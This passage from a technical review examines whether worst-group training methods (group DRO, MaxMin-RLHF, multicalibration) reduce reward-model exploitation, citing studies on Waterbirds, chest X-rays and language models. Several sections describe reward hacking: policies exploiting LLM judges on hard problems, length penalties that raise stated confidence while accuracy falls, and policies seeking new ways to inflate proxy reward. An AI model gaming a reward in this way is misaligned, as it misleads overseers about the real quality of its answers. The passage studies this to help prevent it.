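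Minimizing the average loss gives $b = 0.05$, with a loss of 0.0025 in group A and 0.90 in group B. Minimizing the larger of the two group losses gives $b = 0.5$, with a loss of 0.25 in both groups, but raises the average loss from about 0.05 to 0.25. The two objectives conflict only because the groups share one bonus. A reward model that can recognize the group could learn a separate bonus for each and bring both losses to zero under either objective.

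Losses that training can't remove also affect the worst-group objective. If careless labels add 0.5 to group B's loss at every value of $b$, the solution moves to $b = 0.75$. If they add 1 or more, it moves to $b = 1$, the best bonus for group B alone. A group with unreliable annotators can therefore determine the result of training by itself.

### When reweighting helps

Group DRO was much less effective without early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. When the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training, because almost no training loss remained in any group. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, although their figures show a rise from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds. When ordinary training was stopped early, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7% on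 Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, while average accuracy stayed near 94%.

A later comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), found that group DRO generally corrected models better than retraining only the last layer on a small subset of the data. Its effect on majority groups varied. On one version of an artificial dataset of squares, it raised minority accuracy from almost zero to about 50% but lowered majority accuracy. On another version, majority accuracy stayed high.

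The sizes of the groups don't fully predict which shortcuts a model learns. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, giving it a search tool and a Python interpreter. In some runs they added an irrelevant tag to every factual question. In the worst case, the model ran searches on 40.1% of new mathematics problems that carried the tag, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without it. When they put code-related tags on the mathematics problems instead, the model did not learn a similar habit of running Python on factual questions.

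The imbalance was the same in both experiments, but during training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, so the shortcut formed only for the tool the model had learned to use well. This suggests that a group's risk can change as the policy learns, although the shortcut isn't exploitation, because a needless search doesn't raise the reward. Penalizing each tool call that an LLM judge considered unnecessary almost eliminated the shortcut and didn't require group labels.

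### Hidden groups in medical images

Group DRO needs group labels, but often nobody has labelled the group that matters. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained to detect collapsed lungs in a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition.

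The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The network did worse on the untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones, but the overall AUC mostly reflected treated patients because 80% of the cases had drains.

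A group can also score poorly because its labels are wrong. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, another network had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The dataset labeled only 60% of those cases as abnormal, so the lower AUC reflects errors in the labels as well as the classifier. Reward model audits have the same problem when the judge is less reliable in one language.

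### Groups that want different things

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the worst-group objective to DPO and to a related method with a squared loss. They added a group description to each prompt so the policy could answer each group differently. Their main experiment fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on opinion survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the country's most popular one, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other options.

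Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country than the ordinary version, and the gap between countries narrowed. The paper shows these gains only in plots. According to the paper, the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and a setting can be adjusted to trade worst-group performance off against the average. In simulations where the groups differed only in size, weighting each group by the inverse of its size did nearly as well as the robust method. When the groups were the same size but had different distributions of responses, this weighting had no effect, while the robust method still helped.

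In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) considered users whose groups are unknown. Their method assigns each user to the reward model that best explains the user's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats these two steps. It then trains one policy, updating it at each step to raise the reward of the group whose expected reward is currently lowest. GPT-4 simulated the users, with 60 in each training set. The table gives results for one pair of groups, with win rates measured against the model before training.

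| Training data | Reward model accuracy: majority | Reward model accuracy: minority | Policy win rate: majority | Policy win rate: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
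| MaxMin | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

With unequal groups, a single reward model produced a policy that the majority preferred to the original model but the minority did not. MaxMin raised the minority's win rate by 15 points over the policy trained with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, without lowering the majority's win rate. In the other two pairs of groups, the minority's win rate rose by 10 and 11 points.

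These gains are uncertain because the evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. The MaxMin reward models also seem to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, which makes the 1:1 policy the fairer comparison. The second group's gains over that policy were 8, 2 and 3 points.

MaxMin's rule for choosing the worst-off group compares average scores from separately trained reward models, so an arbitrary offset in one of them could change which group the policy is optimized for.

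Researchers later tried to soften the focus on a single group. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that the max-min rule is the limiting case of a wider family of ways to combine rewards, such as the power means. A developer can use such a family to choose how much extra weight the worse-off group gets. For example, if two groups have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, their ordinary mean is 0.6, their harmonic mean is 0.45 and their minimum is 0.3.

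*APPA* (2026) gives every group an adaptive weight at each step. It criticizes both earlier methods for concentrating updates on the worst group, which is accurate for MaxMin, but Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm also keeps a weight for every group. *MPO: An Efficient Post-Processing Framework for Mixing Diverse Preference Alignment* (2025), which is unrelated to the multilingual method of the same name, adds that MaxMin training can be unstable and takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models.

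### One standard, measured worse for some groups

In these studies, the groups want different answers, so a single policy can't please everyone even if the reward model makes no errors. Exploitation in the usual sense requires a standard that applies to everyone, such as whether an answer is correct, and a proxy that tracks that standard less well for some groups. Waterbirds, the chest X-rays, and some of the newer studies of language models fit that description.

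In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often the policy currently solved them and gave more weight to groups with high losses. Compared with standard training, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 9% to 13% in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. *EQPO* (2025) weights groups during reinforcement learning on clinical reasoning and judges the result by each group's accuracy. By its own calculation, a group with one hundredth as much data as the other gets about nine times more of the training effort than it would under the standard method.

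The mathematics study rewarded correct answers, so policies had almost no gap between proxy and true reward to exploit. Its method of giving hard problems extra weight could do harm if an unreliable judge assigned the rewards. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited LLM judges only on hard problems, so this weighting would train most on the prompts where junk answers get the most credit.

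### Looking for groups nobody has labelled

Slice discovery methods search for groups of examples on which a model does badly. A common version clusters examples by the network's internal representations and looks for clusters with high error rates. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this approach can miss failing groups, because training tends to make networks ignore irrelevant variation and the representation may not contain the property that defines the group.

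There is little evidence on how often the discovered slices are real. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether simple clustering would recover three groups that a radiologist had already identified. It worked for chest drains, which appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. It failed for the two groups in the bone and joint X-rays. Metal hardware, for example, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. Three groups are too few to show much about the general rate, and the test measured how many real groups the method missed, not how many of the groups it reports are false.

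Chance can also determine which group looks worst. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied attempts to raise worst-group accuracy by rewriting a language model's instructions. On a dataset of toxic comments grouped by the identity they mention, the worst of eight groups stayed the worst in fewer than half of their resamples of the test data. The best of 36 instructions raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that picking the best of 36 would gain on average even if none of them helped.

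Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain. In a test with six languages, one set of instructions raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. Accuracy on German fell slightly, making it the new worst language, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Gains that survived these checks did not carry over to other models. Four sets of instructions significantly helped the initially worst group on Gemma 3 12B, but none did on either of two other models, where three of the eight results were significant losses.

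Multicalibration avoids having to pick one set of groups. It starts from a long list of groups that may overlap, such as medical questions, Swahili questions and questions from new users. Suppose a score $f$ is an estimate of the probability that an answer is good ($Y = 1$). Following the definition in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), the error for group $g$ is

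$$\sum_v P(f = v \mid g)\,\big(v - P(Y = 1 \mid f = v,\, g)\big)^2$$

and the score is approximately multicalibrated if this error is small for every group on the list. Among medical answers that score 0.8, about 80% should then be good.

The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. Suppose every answer scores 0.8, and the true rates are 90% for medical questions in English and non-medical questions in Swahili, but 70% for medical questions in Swahili and non-medical questions in English. With equal numbers of each, the score is calibrated for medicine, English and Swahili, but it overrates medical answers in Swahili by 10 points. An auditor would have to list that combination separately, and each added combination needs enough labelled answers to measure its error.

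### Has worst-group training reduced exploitation?

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these methods reduces exploitation as optimization increases. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists reward hacking as future work. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) compares robust and ordinary PPO on three benchmarks. One robust setting scored 61.4, 68.5 and 61.0, against 59.3, 66.2 and 59.8 for ordinary PPO, but final scores don't show whether the proxy and true reward diverged. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses reward hacking with a max-min method, but it takes the worst case over possible reward functions, not over groups of prompts.

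Chakraborty and colleagues trained policies and compared them with the starting model separately for each group. The policies trained on a single reward model seem to have become worse for the minority, so the harm from optimization was concentrated in that group. But the minority and majority had different preferences, so this harm isn't evidence that the policy exploited an error in how the reward model measured a standard both groups shared.

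Higher worst-group accuracy on fixed pairs can't settle the question. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to remove one bias from a reward model, such as a preference for long answers. They proved that every measurement on a fixed set of answers can be identical in four cases that end differently after optimization. True reward can rise without side effects, rise while another bias grows, fail to rise while another bias grows, or fall because the correction goes too far. The four cases differ only in the policy that training starts from. Worst-group accuracy on fixed pairs is one such measurement, so it can be the same in all four cases.

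They also showed the third outcome in practice. When they penalized length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

In another test, a published correction almost removed the correlation between reward and length over a pooled set of answers, cutting it from 0.32 to 0.04. But optimization selects among answers to the same prompt, and within individual prompts on one benchmark, the four strongest reward models now scored longer answers lower. For three of them, the link with length was stronger than before the correction. The paper also surveyed 30 published works on bias mitigation and found none with the evidence needed to show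 that a bias had been removed without being replaced by another.

### Reasons to expect it to help, and reasons not to

Worst-group training should help when a group's errors come from a feature that the policy can learn to produce. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates confident answers in Swahili, the exploitation measure $E$ for the best of 16 answers was 0.59. Halving the reward model's preference for confidence would lower $E$ to 0.32.

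But the groups have to separate out the cases where the misleading feature gives the wrong answer. Sagawa and colleagues grouped images by both label and background, which put the 56 images of waterbirds on land in their own group. Grouping by background alone would have mixed them with many landbirds and hidden the failure. Likewise, if the more confident answer is better in 90% of Swahili comparisons, a reward model that scores answers only by their confidence is right in 90% of them, so Swahili may not look like a weak group. The other 10% need the extra weight, but to put them in their own group, a developer has to suspect in advance that the reward model relies on confidence.

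Multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated on each group in a list, offers a different kind of protection. If a score were calibrated separately on every prompt, best-of-$n$ would be safe, because the chosen answer's average chance of being good would equal its score. Calibration over a group of prompts is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose half the prompts in a group are easy, and every answer to them scores 0.9 and is good 99% of the time. On the hard prompts, 10% of answers score 0.9 and are all bad, while the rest score 0.3 and are good 30% of the time. The score is calibrated for the group, since 90% of all answers that score 0.9 are good. But best-of-16 lowers the share of good answers on hard prompts from 27% to about 6%, because it usually picks one of the overrated answers. Listing hard prompts as a separate group would reveal the miscalibration, so a longer list brings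 the score closer to being safe.

One reason for doubt is that the group with the highest loss may not be the one the policy exploits. For example, a worst-group method might focus on accidental errors in Swahili because they raise the loss, and leave uncorrected a rare but repeatable error in English that a policy could learn to exploit.

Methods that measure each group's success by the proxy reward have a more basic problem, because exploitation makes a group look successful. Suppose the policy has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.4 on tax questions, and 0.6 for both on cooking questions. Max-min training on the proxy would focus on cooking questions because their proxy reward is lower. That would reduce the optimization pressure on tax questions, and ByteDance's selection of low-scoring prompts may have had a similar effect. But max-min training wouldn't correct the existing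 exploitation on tax questions, and it would push the policy to find new ways to raise its proxy reward on cooking questions.

To test this directly, researchers could train two reward models on the same comparisons, one with the ordinary loss and one with the worst-group loss, and optimize a policy against each. They would then compare the policies' true reward by group at equal KL divergence, and track features of the answers such as length and confidence. If the policy optimized against the worst-group model stopped becoming overconfident in Swahili but its Swahili answers grew longer and no better, the worst-group loss would only have changed the form of the exploitation.
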